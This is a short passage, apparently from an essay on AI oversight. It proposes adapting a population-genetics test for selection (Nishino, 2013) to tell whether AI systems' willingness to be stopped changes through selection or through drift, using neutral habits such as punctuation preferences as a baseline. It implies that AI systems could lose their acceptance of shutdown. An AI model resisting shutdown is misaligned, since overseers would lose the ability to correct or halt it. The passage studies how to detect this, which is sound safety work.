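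*Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies* (Nishino, 2013) describes a method that AI developers might be able to adapt. The original test assumes a constant population size. Nishino instead estimates drift from changes in other, independent genes, then checks whether the gene of interest has changed more than they have. AI developers could compare willingness to stop with harmless habits that nobody selects for, such as a preference for certain punctuation. If willingness to stop changed much faster than dozens of such habits, drift would be an unlikely explanation. Biased training could produce the same pattern, so developers would also have to check how retraining changes a single system when nobody is choosing among candidates.
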